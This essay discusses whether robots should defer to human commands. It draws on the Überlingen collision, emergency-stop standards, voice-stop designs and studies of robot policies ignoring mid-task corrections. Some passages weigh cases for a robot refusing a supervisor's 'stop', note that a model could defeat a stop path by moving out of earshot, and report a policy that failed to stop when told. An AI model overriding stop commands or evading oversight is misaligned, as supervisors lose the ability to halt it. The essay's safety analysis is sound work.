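Aviation has had to decide what should happen when a spoken order conflicts with a machine's warning. On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on courses that crossed at right angles. One was a Tupolev airliner taking 60 passengers, most of them schoolchildren, and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots, flying to Brussels. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both and could direct them only by voice.

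According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau, the air traffic controller was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was busy with a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but couldn't reach him by phone.

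Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of controllers. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. At high altitude, it announces "traffic, traffic" when less than 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Crews should respond within five seconds, without asking the controller first.

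The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. The message took almost eight seconds to say. As he finished and the Tupolev's pilot began to push the nose down, TCAS announced "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing.

The Boeing's captain began to descend about two seconds later. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller, who did not know about the advisories, repeated his order and told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

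Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on TCAS advice. The controller had turned back to the Airbus and missed the message. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb faster, and the copilot pointed this out. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The BFU concluded that the controller's late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The sequence also mattered, because the BFU assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

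The written guidance gave the crew some reason for their choice. Their flight manual ranked air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could easily take to mean that the controller came first.

Two Japan Airlines aircraft had already nearly collided in 2001, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. They missed each other by about 135 metres, and the violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on one aircraft. Japan's investigators called for a clear rule that TCAS takes priority, but their report came out 11 days after the collision over Überlingen.

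### A rule that settles the conflict in advance

Some guidance already told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. This guidance appears in training objectives from 1997, reproduced in a letter from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2022). But the BFU found that the rules as a whole were incomplete and partly contradictory, and ICAO changed them in 2003.

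The current British version, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. They must also tell the controller as soon as their workload permits, deviate no more than necessary and return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over. After a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

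The rule worked in an encounter described by EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation. Both crews followed their TCAS advisories against the controller's instructions and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. They also reported the advisories to the controller, who gave no further orders. Reporting matters because a controller who hasn't heard of an advisory may unknowingly contradict it, as ICAO notes in its procedures. A robot that disobeys without telling its supervisor creates the same problem, because the supervisor keeps correcting a movement the robot is no longer making.

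Advocates of intelligent disobedience can fairly cite this rule as a case where a machine's warning should override a person's order, but it gives pilots very little room for judgement. The BFU argued that only one procedure was permissible after a TCAS advisory, because the crew has no better basis for a decision. The crews of both the Tupolev and the Boeing needed someone to have settled beforehand whether the warning or the order took priority. For robots, the accident supports fixed priorities for particular hazards much more strongly than it supports a general permission to disobey.

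### What TCAS has and a robot lacks

TCAS predicts only whether another aircraft will come too close, using measured distances and heights. It then advises the pilot to change vertical speed or keep it within limits. A household robot that refuses the command "let go" may be relying on its judgement of what is in the cup, where someone's lap is and how hot tea has to be to scald. Regulators can test TCAS against a defined set of encounters, but no comparable list exists for everything a household robot might misjudge.

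Pilots should trust a TCAS advisory largely because it is coordinated with the one given to the other aircraft. The Tupolev's crew should have climbed partly because TCAS was directing the Boeing to descend. A robot's actions aren't coordinated this way with those of the people around it. Someone who says "stop" may already be reaching toward where they expect the arm to halt, and a robot that continues for good reasons could hit their hand.

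TCAS also leaves the controls to a pilot, who may reject an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot in command responsible for avoiding a collision. In a robot run by a single learned model, the same model would judge the danger, decide to disobey and move the arm, so one error could affect all three steps.

Even with these supports, crews have applied the exception too broadly. TCAS takes priority only after a resolution advisory, but EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes crews who ignored controllers after a "traffic, traffic" alert or after seeing another aircraft on their display. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warned of the opposite mistake, that crews could read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they saw outside. If trained pilots misjudge when such a narrow exception applies, a robot with a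 broader exception will probably do worse.

A newer system, ACAS Xa, is somewhat closer to how a robot decides. According to FlightGlobal, it replaces the fixed rules of TCAS with a statistical model of where the other aircraft is likely to go, and it filters out many low-risk alerts. So a system that uses probabilities can do this kind of job, though the job is still limited to keeping aircraft apart.

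### Refusing "go" and refusing "stop"

When a guide dog wrongly refuses a command to start moving, its handler loses a few seconds and can listen for traffic, ask a passer-by or repeat the command. It is more dangerous for a robot to wrongly refuse "stop", because the robot keeps moving and its supervisor may have no other way to halt it.

| Command | If the robot wrongly refuses | If the robot wrongly obeys |
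|---|---|---|
| "Go", "pour" or "let go" | Usually a delay | Possible harm, perhaps irreversible |
| "Stop" | Harm that the supervisor can't prevent | Usually a delay, occasionally harm |

Like "go", "pour" and "let go" are commands to start something. A robot can refuse them when they look dangerous and still obey every "stop" at once, as the defenders of deference want. A robot that does both tends to stay still when it is unsure.

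Refusing a command to move can also be dangerous. Suppose a guide robot has taken its handler halfway across a road and then refuses "forward" because a bicycle is approaching. Stopping avoids the bicycle but may leave the handler in front of a lorry. Once a robot is in motion, obeying and refusing often both carry risks, and a safeguard that checks only whether the next step is dangerous will miss the danger of stopping.

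### When stopping is the danger

The Überlingen collision offers little guidance on when a robot should refuse "stop", because an airliner can't stop in mid-air. Most robots on the ground can stop, and a designer can usually make stopping safe. A robot lifting a patient out of bed can hold the patient steady instead of cutting the power to its arms, and a walking robot can put its foot down before it halts. It may sometimes be better for a robot to finish lowering a load before it stops.

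An outright refusal makes sense only when staying in place is harmful. A powered wheelchair might be crossing a railway line when its user, startled by a noise, says "stop". If a train is coming, the wheelchair should get off the track first. Likewise, a rescue robot dragging someone out of a burning room should get them out before stopping, even if they cry "stop" in pain.

Such moments are rare, which makes them hard to recognise reliably. Suppose one stop command in 1,000 comes when stopping is dangerous, and the robot recognises 90% of these cases but also wrongly detects danger in 1% of ordinary ones. Over 1,000 stop commands, it will on average refuse 0.9 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about 92% of its refusals will be mistakes. Refusing reduces total harm only if obeying a dangerous stop does at least 11 times as much harm, on average, as ignoring an ordinary one. That may be true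 when a train is involved, but it is much less likely with a hot drink.

If the detector instead raised a false alarm only once in 10,000 ordinary cases, 90% of the refusals would be right. A robot is more likely to reach that standard for a single well-defined hazard than for danger in general. The wheelchair could combine a map of railway crossings with a sensor that detects approaching trains. If both indicated danger, it would announce "train", leave the track by the shortest route and then stop. Otherwise, it would obey immediately.

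## Keep stopping outside the model

In many voice-controlled robots, the word "stop" passes through the same speech recogniser, language model and learned policy as every other request. If one of these misinterprets the scene, crashes or loses its network connection, it can delay or lose the command meant to limit the damage. Safety engineers therefore want a separate *stop path*, meaning hardware and software that carry the stop command to the motors without passing it through the model.

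Deference training is meant to produce a model that lets a stop command through. With a separate stop path, it doesn't matter whether the model would do so, and engineers can replace the model without having to show again that the robot stops. The path is also simple enough to test thoroughly on its own. But it meets only the first of Soares and colleagues' five requirements, that the robot stops when the supervisor says so. A model can still make the stop path useless without interfering with it, by steering the robot out of earshot or parking it next to a noisy extractor fan.

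### What an emergency stop has to do

Factories have long relied on a separate stop, usually a red button. The main international standard is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has had it under periodic review since October 2025. Its conditions include these:

- A single human action triggers the stop.
- It is available at all times and overrides every other function, without impairing protective ones such as freeing a trapped person.
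- It stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset doesn't start the machine again.
- It halts dangerous movement without creating new dangers.
- Nobody has to weigh the consequences before using it.

The designer has to weigh the consequences of a stop in advance so that the user doesn't have to. The operator in *Somatic Safety* had to stop a robot while worrying about spoiling a dancer's session. A supervisor who wonders whether "stop" will tip the tea into their lap may also hesitate while the cup keeps moving.

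IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. With a full cup in the gripper, category 0 is risky because an arm without brakes sags when it loses power. Category 2 would let the arm keep holding the cup level, but ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment.

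ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots revised in 2025, separates the emergency stop, which a person triggers, from the protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers. Neither was designed with speech in mind. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards are adapting more slowly than the technology.

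### Whether a spoken word can qualify

ISO defines an emergency stop device as a manually actuated control, which on an ordinary reading excludes a microphone. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists palm buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as the usual forms. A spoken stop would also be hard to keep available at all times, because a vacuum cleaner can drown it out.

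The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets similar conditions. An emergency stop control must be clearly visible and quickly accessible, and it must be impossible to engage it without triggering a stop. A voice detector that misses a shouted "stop" arguably fails this last condition. A power or network failure also must not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command, or make it drop what it is holding. A robot that sends its supervisor's "stop" to an online speech service would have trouble complying.

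The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. EUROGIP also describes an amendment, in effect since 27 July 2026, that moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them in. Until it does, manufacturers won't know exactly what the law will require of a learned component with a safety function, which could include a detector for the word "stop". Machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories are exempt, and that probably covers many experimental voice-controlled arms.

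A designer can therefore offer a spoken stop only in addition to a conventional one. In *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN*, Oh, Jung and Kim (2025) describe a puzzle-solving arm with four kinds of stop: a physical button that disconnects the power, a software command, the Korean word for "stop", and an automatic stop when the arm meets an outside force above 5 newtons. A supervisor who can only speak has to rely on the word and the automatic stop, which works only after the arm has touched something. Engineers still need to make the spoken stop as dependable as they can, even though the standards don't recognise it as an emergency stop.

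### VoiceGuard, component by component

In the wheelchair arm that Xiao and Cossovich built, a spoken stop bypasses the model. A program called the *local gate* runs on a laptop and contains two detectors. One detects the wake phrase "Hey Rudi". The other is always on, and when it detects "stop" or "pause", it signals the arm controller directly, without a network connection or a call to any large model. Audio leaves the laptop only after the wake phrase, which keeps nearby conversation away from the cloud.

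Every other request goes through several more components. After the wake phrase, the *router*, a version of Google's Gemini that processes audio directly, turns the request into a structured packet. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", the packet lists the cup as the target and the user's mouth as the destination. It also names the program module to run, specifies the checks to pass and includes a transcript for later auditing. "Bring that" prompts a question about which object the user means, and a remark to a caregiver should produce no packet.

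A *dispatcher* that follows fixed rules then applies five checks in order:

1. The function and its fields match a fixed list.
2. The target and destination are present and unambiguous.
3. A trained module exists for the task, and the task is authorised.
4. The controller is ready, the target is visible and no interruption is active.
5. Step size, speed and reach stay within set limits.

If a detail is missing or ambiguous, the system asks about it. After any other failure, the arm doesn't move. Once a packet passes, the dispatcher hands over to a small VLA trained for that one pair of target and destination. The VLA receives the same fixed instruction used in its training, so free-form speech never reaches it. The arm controller, which turns the VLA's action chunks into movements, also receives the stop signal.

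The local gate also uses some machine learning, since its software, openWakeWord, recognises words with small neural networks. But the detector has no information about cups or mouths, so it can't reject a stop as unnecessary, though it can miss the word. The laptop or the arm controller could also crash, and either failure might block a stop. A wired switch that cuts the motor power would still work after either crash.

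Xiao and Cossovich tested the three main functions separately. The first author spoke 60 utterances: ten phrasings of each of four supported requests, and 20 that were ambiguous or not meant for the robot. The system handled 55 correctly. They don't break down the five errors, which matters because ignoring a request is much safer than moving the arm when the speaker was talking to someone else. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries, and most of the failures were missed grasps. It halted on all 20 stop commands, and the median time from the end of the command to the last movement of any joint was 210 milliseconds.

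The movement policy failed one delivery in five, while the stop worked every time, as it should if it runs on a separate path. The evidence is still thin. Twenty successful stops don't rule out a detector that misses one command in ten, and a median doesn't show how slow the slowest stops were, though those are the most likely to hurt someone. The users were lab members with a fixed tray. A study with wheelchair users is under ethics review.

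### From seconds to centimetres

Other voice-controlled robots are much slower to stop. *Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) describes a robot that holds tissue taut while a surgeon works. The robot took an average of 1.29 seconds to respond to "stop", measured from the end of the word to the start of the robot's action. The word went through the same recogniser and matching step as the other six commands. "Tense", which makes the robot grasp the tissue and pull, was slightly faster at 1.14 seconds.

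Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, report a general delay of 2.6 seconds between the end of a spoken command and the start of motion for a simulated robot 25 centimetres tall. For stop commands, the language step took 0.1 seconds instead of the usual 1.3, so the stages add up to about 1.4 seconds. But as they describe the control loop, the system listens again only after a movement has run for its set time, three seconds by default, so a "stop" spoken during the movement might have no effect. They consider the system too slow for dodging obstacles by voice and intend it for giving one command after another.

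| Robot | Clock stops at | Delay after speech | Travel at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair arm, "stop" | Last joint movement | 0.21 s | 10 cm |
| Surgical assistant, "stop" | Start of response | 1.29 s | 65 cm |
| Small biped, "stop" (sum of stages) | Start of response | 1.4 s | 70 cm |
| Small biped, any command | Start of response | 2.6 s | 1.3 m |

The wheelchair arm's figure already includes braking, so 10 centimetres is an upper limit. The others leave it out. A robot that moves at speed $v$, starts to brake after a delay $t$ and slows down at a constant rate $a$ travels

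$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Oh and colleagues limit their emergency-stop deceleration to 2 m/s². At 0.5 m/s, braking at that rate adds about 6 centimetres to the stopping distance, so the surgical assistant would need roughly 71 centimetres to stop.

A spoken stop can bypass the planner and still be slow. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, "STOP" skips all the planning layers, yet the stop latency averaged 1.41 seconds, though the paper gives no start or end point for the measurement. The word still had to pass through a general transcription service. VoiceGuard's detector runs locally and only has to tell a couple of words from everything else, which probably accounts for most of the difference in latency. Oh and colleagues state that all their emergency stops take effect within 100 milliseconds. But their system sends speech to an online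 recogniser in one-second pieces, so for the spoken stop that figure presumably covers only what happens after recognition.

All these delays begin when the supervisor has finished speaking. If the supervisor takes one second to notice the problem and half a second to say "stop", a robot at 0.5 m/s travels another 75 centimetres, compared with 10 during VoiceGuard's delay. Slowing the robot shortens that extra distance, which no detector can do. With VoiceGuard's delay included, the total is 1.71 seconds, so a cup that has to stop within 10 centimetres can't move faster than about 6 centimetres a second. The speed limit in the dispatcher's fifth check is therefore at least as important to the supervisor's safety as a fast detector.

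### When the robot hears nothing

In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a radio stop button they built for a tracked rescue robot from about €83 of parts. They switched it 1,000 times in each of five settings and measured how long the motor power took to change after the handset was switched. They timed the release, which gave a cleaner measurement than the stop. With a clear line of sight at 12 metres, the delay averaged 8 milliseconds. With only the slowest of the button's three radio links, it was 249 milliseconds and never more than 268. These figures exclude any motion after the power changes, but VoiceGuard's 210 milliseconds is still in the same range as the slowest link.

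The bigger difference is what happens when the link fails. The handset transmits its state about 20 times a second, and the robot stops if it receives nothing for 300 milliseconds. A flat battery, a broken antenna or too great a distance therefore stops the robot. A voice stop can't work this way, because a satisfied supervisor says nothing, and the robot can't distinguish that silence from a dead microphone unless it has some other way to check.

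Designers can build in a partial check that a spoken stop command would be heard. The robot could stop whenever the audio stream breaks off, or play a faint test tone from time to time and halt if its microphone doesn't pick up the tone. It could also slow down when background noise is too loud for its detector to work. These measures would detect a microphone that is broken or drowned out by noise, but not a supervisor who has lost their voice or started to choke.

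### Noise, strained voices and false alarms

People shout, gasp and repeat themselves when something goes wrong, and some recognisers cope badly with that. The surgical robot of Davila and colleagues compares what it heard with each of its seven commands by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the length of the command:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the command}}.$$

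The robot accepts a command only if the command's word error rate is below a threshold. In a one-word command, a single mistake gives a rate of 100%. This happens if the recogniser writes "top" instead of "stop" (one substitution) or if a frightened surgeon says "stop, stop" (one insertion). With any threshold up to 100%, the robot would reject both. Word error rate suits long sentences, where one wrong word is a small fraction of the whole, but it is a poor choice for "stop", the most urgent command. A simple remedy is to accept any utterance that contains "stop" or something close to it.

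Errors also accumulate when a command passes through several components. In Singh and Makhabel's system, speech capture succeeded 93% of the time and transcription 90%. The language step interpreted every stop command correctly, but if the two earlier stages fail independently, only $0.93 \times 0.90 \approx 84\%$ of stop commands would reach it. Oh and colleagues report 94% accuracy for their Korean commands, so about one command in 17 fails.

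Published tests tend to use easy conditions. Davila and colleagues tested two non-native English speakers, who wore a noise-cancelling headset. *Architecting Large Action Models* had three participants. Neither of these studies, nor Xiao and Cossovich's, tested loud background noise or weak or slurred speech. Yet conditions such as motor neurone disease can weaken both the arms and the voice, so a detector may work worst for the people who most need a spoken stop. A designer could record the supervisor saying "stop" when tired, lying down or out of breath, and tune the detector on those recordings.

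A more sensitive detector misses fewer commands but reacts to more sounds that aren't commands. It will halt the arm when it hears "don't stop" or when someone on television says "stop". The robot's own voice could set it off if a spoken prompt contains the word. As the defenders of deference point out, a needless stop usually does little harm, which is a reason to choose a sensitive setting. If the detector raises a false alarm once every two hours and the arm moves for half an hour a day, the user gets a needless stop about every four days, which most people would tolerate. With a false alarm every five minutes, the user would be interrupted six times a day and would have a strong reason to switch the detector off.

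An unusual stop word would cause fewer false alarms, but visitors wouldn't know it, and people under stress fall back on familiar words. VoiceGuard's detector responds only to "stop" and "pause", so it misses a user who cries "no!" as the cup drifts toward their eye. But "no" is so common in conversation that adding it would cause far more false alarms.

### Releasing the stop

A stop that ends by itself is dangerous because the robot may resume the movement that caused the alarm while someone is reaching in to help. Engineers therefore make the stop *latch*, meaning it holds until someone releases it. The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models* has a latching stop that is released by the word "OKAY".

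That is risky because "okay" is one of the most common words in conversation, and people are especially likely to say it just after a fright, as in "okay, I'm coming". The robot also resumes when it hears the word, whereas both ISO and the European Union require that resetting an emergency stop only permits a restart and does not trigger one. A safer design would stop the robot with one word that anyone could say in a panic, but require two deliberate utterances to restart it. A longer, less common phrase would lift the stop while the robot stayed still, and a new instruction would then start it moving.

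Latching also means the robot may have to hold its position for a long time. For an arm holding a full cup, the best spoken stop is usually a category 2 stop, which keeps the power on so the arm can hold its position. The Machinery Regulation allows a similar "operational stop" if the machine monitors and maintains its standstill. The handset that Fabian and colleagues built has one button that cuts the power and another that stops the robot without cutting it. A voice-supervised arm could likewise hold its position on "stop", while a caregiver could use a physical button to cut the power.

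### Anyone may stop the robot, but only the supervisor may direct it

Xiao and Cossovich note that the microphone picks up caregivers' speech as easily as the user's, and they describe no way to tell the speakers apart. The wake phrase doesn't solve this, since a visitor can say "Hey Rudi" too. Software can compare a voice with stored samples, but it can wrongly reject the right person, and is most likely to do so when fear or pain has changed their voice. The user could be burned if the software rejects "stop", whereas a rejected "bring the cup" only has to be repeated.

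This suggests that the robot should halt for anyone but take every other instruction only from its supervisor. European Union machinery law already contains a version of this rule. When a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. People can endanger each other by steering the same machine, but rarely by stopping it.

The rule also lets other people stop the robot when they see a danger the operator has missed. A nurse may notice tissue tearing while the surgeon is looking elsewhere, or a visitor may see a child run toward the arm. The robot does not respond if a bystander shouts "left!", even if left is the right direction, but it stops if they shout "stop". Davila and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the speech recogniser on the voices of the surgeons who will use it. That could make it worse at recognising the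 nurse, so under this rule the stop detector should be trained on many voices, and only the recognition of other commands should be tuned to the surgeons.

The rule lets anyone in the room freeze the robot arm, even when the supervisor eats and drinks with it and depends on it much as other people depend on their hands. An impatient caregiver could halt a meal, and a bored sibling could do it for fun. Requiring permission to stop the arm would be worse, since the one person who sees the danger might not have it. A better protection is to let only the supervisor release the stop, and to make that quick, so that each unwelcome stop lasts a few seconds. A log of who spoke and when would show who abuses the rule.

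But this protection depends on the voice check recognizing the supervisor, who may have just had a fright and sound unlike themselves. If the check fails, the arm stays frozen with the cup in front of their face. A second way to release it, such as a head-operated switch for the supervisor or a button for the caregiver, would cover that case. The rule also lets a stranger stop a wheelchair on a railway crossing. Any narrow exception the designer makes there for the supervisor's own "stop" has to apply to everyone else's as well.

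### What the stop path can't carry

The stop path is fast and dependable because it handles so little. Corrections such as "no, not there" and "the lid is loose" still need the model to interpret them, and VoiceGuard has no separate route for them. "A bit to the left" would need the wake phrase, the router and all five checks. It would fail the third check because each trained module covers one object and one destination, and none covers small adjustments.

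The checks establish that a request is complete, authorised and within the arm's limits. They don't test whether it is wise, either. A request to bring a cup of boiling tea to the user's mouth would pass all five if a module for the cup existed.

A stop also leaves the task unfinished. The arm is now holding the cup ten centimetres from where it should be, and its owner can't push the arm away. To get the cup to their mouth or back to the table, they have to give the robot another instruction, which goes through the same model that put the cup in the wrong place.

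## Can a robot change course once it is moving?

All five views assume that a robot's movement will change once it accepts a correction. If the underlying policy continues as before, it doesn't matter whether the robot accepted the correction at once or first weighed it as evidence. In tests from 2025 and 2026, policies often did continue as before, even when they could follow the same instruction almost perfectly if given it at the start of a task.

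### A new instruction halfway through

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks for robot arms. The ten tasks in one part of it, LIBERO-Goal, share the same scene, so only the instruction determines whether the robot should move the bowl or turn on the stove. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) took three VLAs that succeed on these tasks more than 90% of the time and changed the instruction partway through. The VLAs then completed the new task 25%, 30% and 40% of the time.

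The chance of success falls quickly as the first task progresses. *DeRail* (2026) tested five policies on all 90 possible switches between the ten tasks. Two of them, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are *world action models*, which predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. The times below assume 20 movements a second.

| Policy | Switch after 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1 s | 1.25 s |
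|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41% | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| π0 | 72% | 32% | 30% | 13% |
| π0.5 | 90% | 73% | 52% | 34% |
| Fast-WAM | 82% | 57% | 33% | 20% |
| LingBot-VA | 94% | 82% | 68% | 59% |

When the instruction changed after three seconds, π0.5 succeeded 18% of the time. A supervisor who takes one second to notice an error and two more to state the correction would use up those three seconds. On a physical arm, π0 picked up the right block in only 22 of 80 trials after being told to switch from the red block to the blue one or from blue to red.

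*DeRail* also tested whether a VLA can learn to stop on command. The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm didn't move. They then gave that instruction in the middle of other tasks. Over the next second, the gripper travelled 7.9 centimetres on average. After five seconds, it was an average of 23 centimetres from where it should have stopped, and more than 10 centimetres away in all 50 runs.

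The training examples only showed an arm that was still from the start, so examples of a moving arm coming to rest might have helped. But the result gives engineers who want a separate stop path a strong argument, because this policy didn't stop even though it had no goal to protect and no reason to resist its supervisor.

### Why the old task wins

The simplest explanation is that these policies depend far more on visual input than on instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69% of the LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completed 52%, because in most of LIBERO the scene alone indicates which task the robot learned there. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't indicate the task, both fell to about 10%. *LangForce* (2026) found a similar pattern on simulated kitchen tasks, where a model trained without instructions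 succeeded 44.6% of the time and one trained with them 47.8%. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

Fang and colleagues then asked for feasible but unfamiliar tasks in the same scenes. π0.5 did what they asked 13% of the time and did the familiar task instead 61% of the time. In one set of scenes, removing the familiar object raised the average success rate of three VLAs from 20% to 40%.

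The strongest cue seems to be the gripper's position. In another *DeRail* experiment, OpenVLA-OFT was approaching a bowl when the instruction changed to "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. When the researchers masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17. When they instead hid the gripper's current position from the cameras, it never closed the gripper.

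Chen, Tian and colleagues trace this behaviour to the training data. Let $S$ be what the robot senses, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the action. The influence of the words is the *conditional mutual information*

$$I(A; L \mid S) = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, L),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. It is the amount by which knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action. At the start of a task, the arm might go to the bowl, the bottle or the stove, so the instruction matters a great deal. Two centimetres above the bowl, nearly every demonstration continues with a grasp, and the instruction adds almost nothing. A policy that learns by copying loses nothing there by ignoring the words. The block-pushing robot of Lynch and colleagues probably avoided this problem because its training data was more varied.

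Researchers can add demonstrations in which the instruction changes partway. When Chen, Tian and colleagues did this, success rose by about 10 percentage points in simulation and by a factor of 2.2 in a real kitchen.

*DeRail* instead amplifies whatever influence the words already have. Its method asks the policy what it would do under the new instruction and what it would do under the old one, and then exaggerates the difference:

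$$a = a_{\text{new}} + w\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose the old instruction moves the gripper 4 millimetres toward the red block, and the new one moves it 3 millimetres toward the red block and 1 toward the blue. With $w = 1$, the gripper moves 2 millimetres toward each. The full method also steers away from other tasks whose usual paths run close to the gripper. On the physical arm, it raised successes from 22 to 52 out of 80. But where the two instructions produce the same movement, the difference between them is zero, so no value of $w$ will help.

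More emphasis on language can also backfire. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, in which an instruction triggers a familiar movement toward a familiar place. A robot that does this will respond to "the other cup" by reaching for where that cup stood during training.

### Movements already on their way

Action chunks cause a further delay. Even if the robot discards the rest of the old chunk as soon as the supervisor speaks, its policy needs time to compute a new one.

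Under *synchronous* execution, the robot stands still during that time. Under *asynchronous* execution, it continues with the old chunk, which keeps the motion smooth. If the computation takes $\delta$ seconds and the robot makes one movement every $\Delta t$ seconds, it makes

$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor$$

more movements that belong to the old task. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites a delay of 321 milliseconds for a large VLA that engineers had already optimised for speed. At 50 movements a second, that makes 16 movements, and a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels another 6.4 centimetres toward the wrong cup. Many current models are faster.

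Some asynchronous methods also fit the start of each new chunk to the movements the robot is already committed to (*JEPA-Tuner*, 2026). This prevents jerks while the task stays the same, but when the supervisor says "the other cup", it can prolong the movement they are trying to end.

Designers usually prefer asynchronous execution because a robot that stalls while it computes reacts slowly (*VLASH*, 2025). For spoken corrections, the stall is an advantage because a stationary robot gets no further into the wrong task. A designer could run the robot asynchronously in normal use and switch to synchronous execution whenever the supervisor speaks, provided the robot can safely hold its load.

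But chunks explain only a small part of the failures. *DeRail* discarded the old chunk and cleared any memory of the old task at every switch, yet the policies still failed.

### Going back before going on

A policy that has learned a task only from certain starting positions can do the task if the robot first returns to one of them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, call this *undo before redo*. The robot records its movement commands. After a correction, it runs them in reverse order and in the opposite direction, with the gripper open, and then starts the new instruction. The method needs no extra training.

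No human supervisor took part in these experiments. In the main test, a script replaced a wrong instruction with the right one after the robot had carried out three action chunks. Each figure below comes from 45 simulated episodes.

| Policy and correction | Success without retracing | Success after retracing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, different task | 7% | 91% |
| Cosmos Policy, different task | 20% | 100% |
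| Fast-WAM, different object | 71% | 100% |
| Cosmos Policy, different object | 47% | 100% |

Both policies had clearly learned the new tasks and failed only because of where the arm was when the instruction changed. Changing the object was easier than changing the task, probably because the robot still had to pick something up and put it in the same basket.

In a second test, the robot started with the wrong instruction, as if it had misheard. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, knew the real request and had to notice the mistake by watching the robot. With retracing, the two policies completed 96% and 100% of the requested tasks. When the robot retraced only after the agent reported that it was doing something else, the rates fell to 56% and 76%, because by then it was often too late.

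The robot also lost progress when it retraced at every new wording, because the agent sometimes only rephrased a request that the robot was already carrying out correctly. A supervisor who says "yes, the white one, by the plate" is also rephrasing, so the robot has to distinguish a correction from encouragement.

Retracing also takes time, about a second and a half for three chunks (30 movements), which is as long as the original motion took. The agent's own checks took about eight seconds each, and the robot held still during them. A person watching would often be quicker. If a cup is heading toward someone's face, going back is at least a sensible direction, because the arm has just travelled that path without hitting anything. But the robot retraces the path without looking, so it could hit a hand that has since moved in behind it.

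The greater limitation is that the robot can reverse its own movements but not their effects. Tilting a jug back stops the flow of tea, but the tea already poured stays in the wrong cup. A surgical robot can reopen its scissors, but the tube remains cut, and drawing a blade back along its path may cut more tissue. In these cases, a correction has to arrive before the irreversible step. After that, the robot needs a plan to repair the damage, which is a new task it may never have learned.

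Retracing a movement with the gripper open can cause problems even when the task is reversible. It works if the robot has reached for the wrong object but not lifted it, but a robot holding a full cup would drop it as soon as it started retracing.

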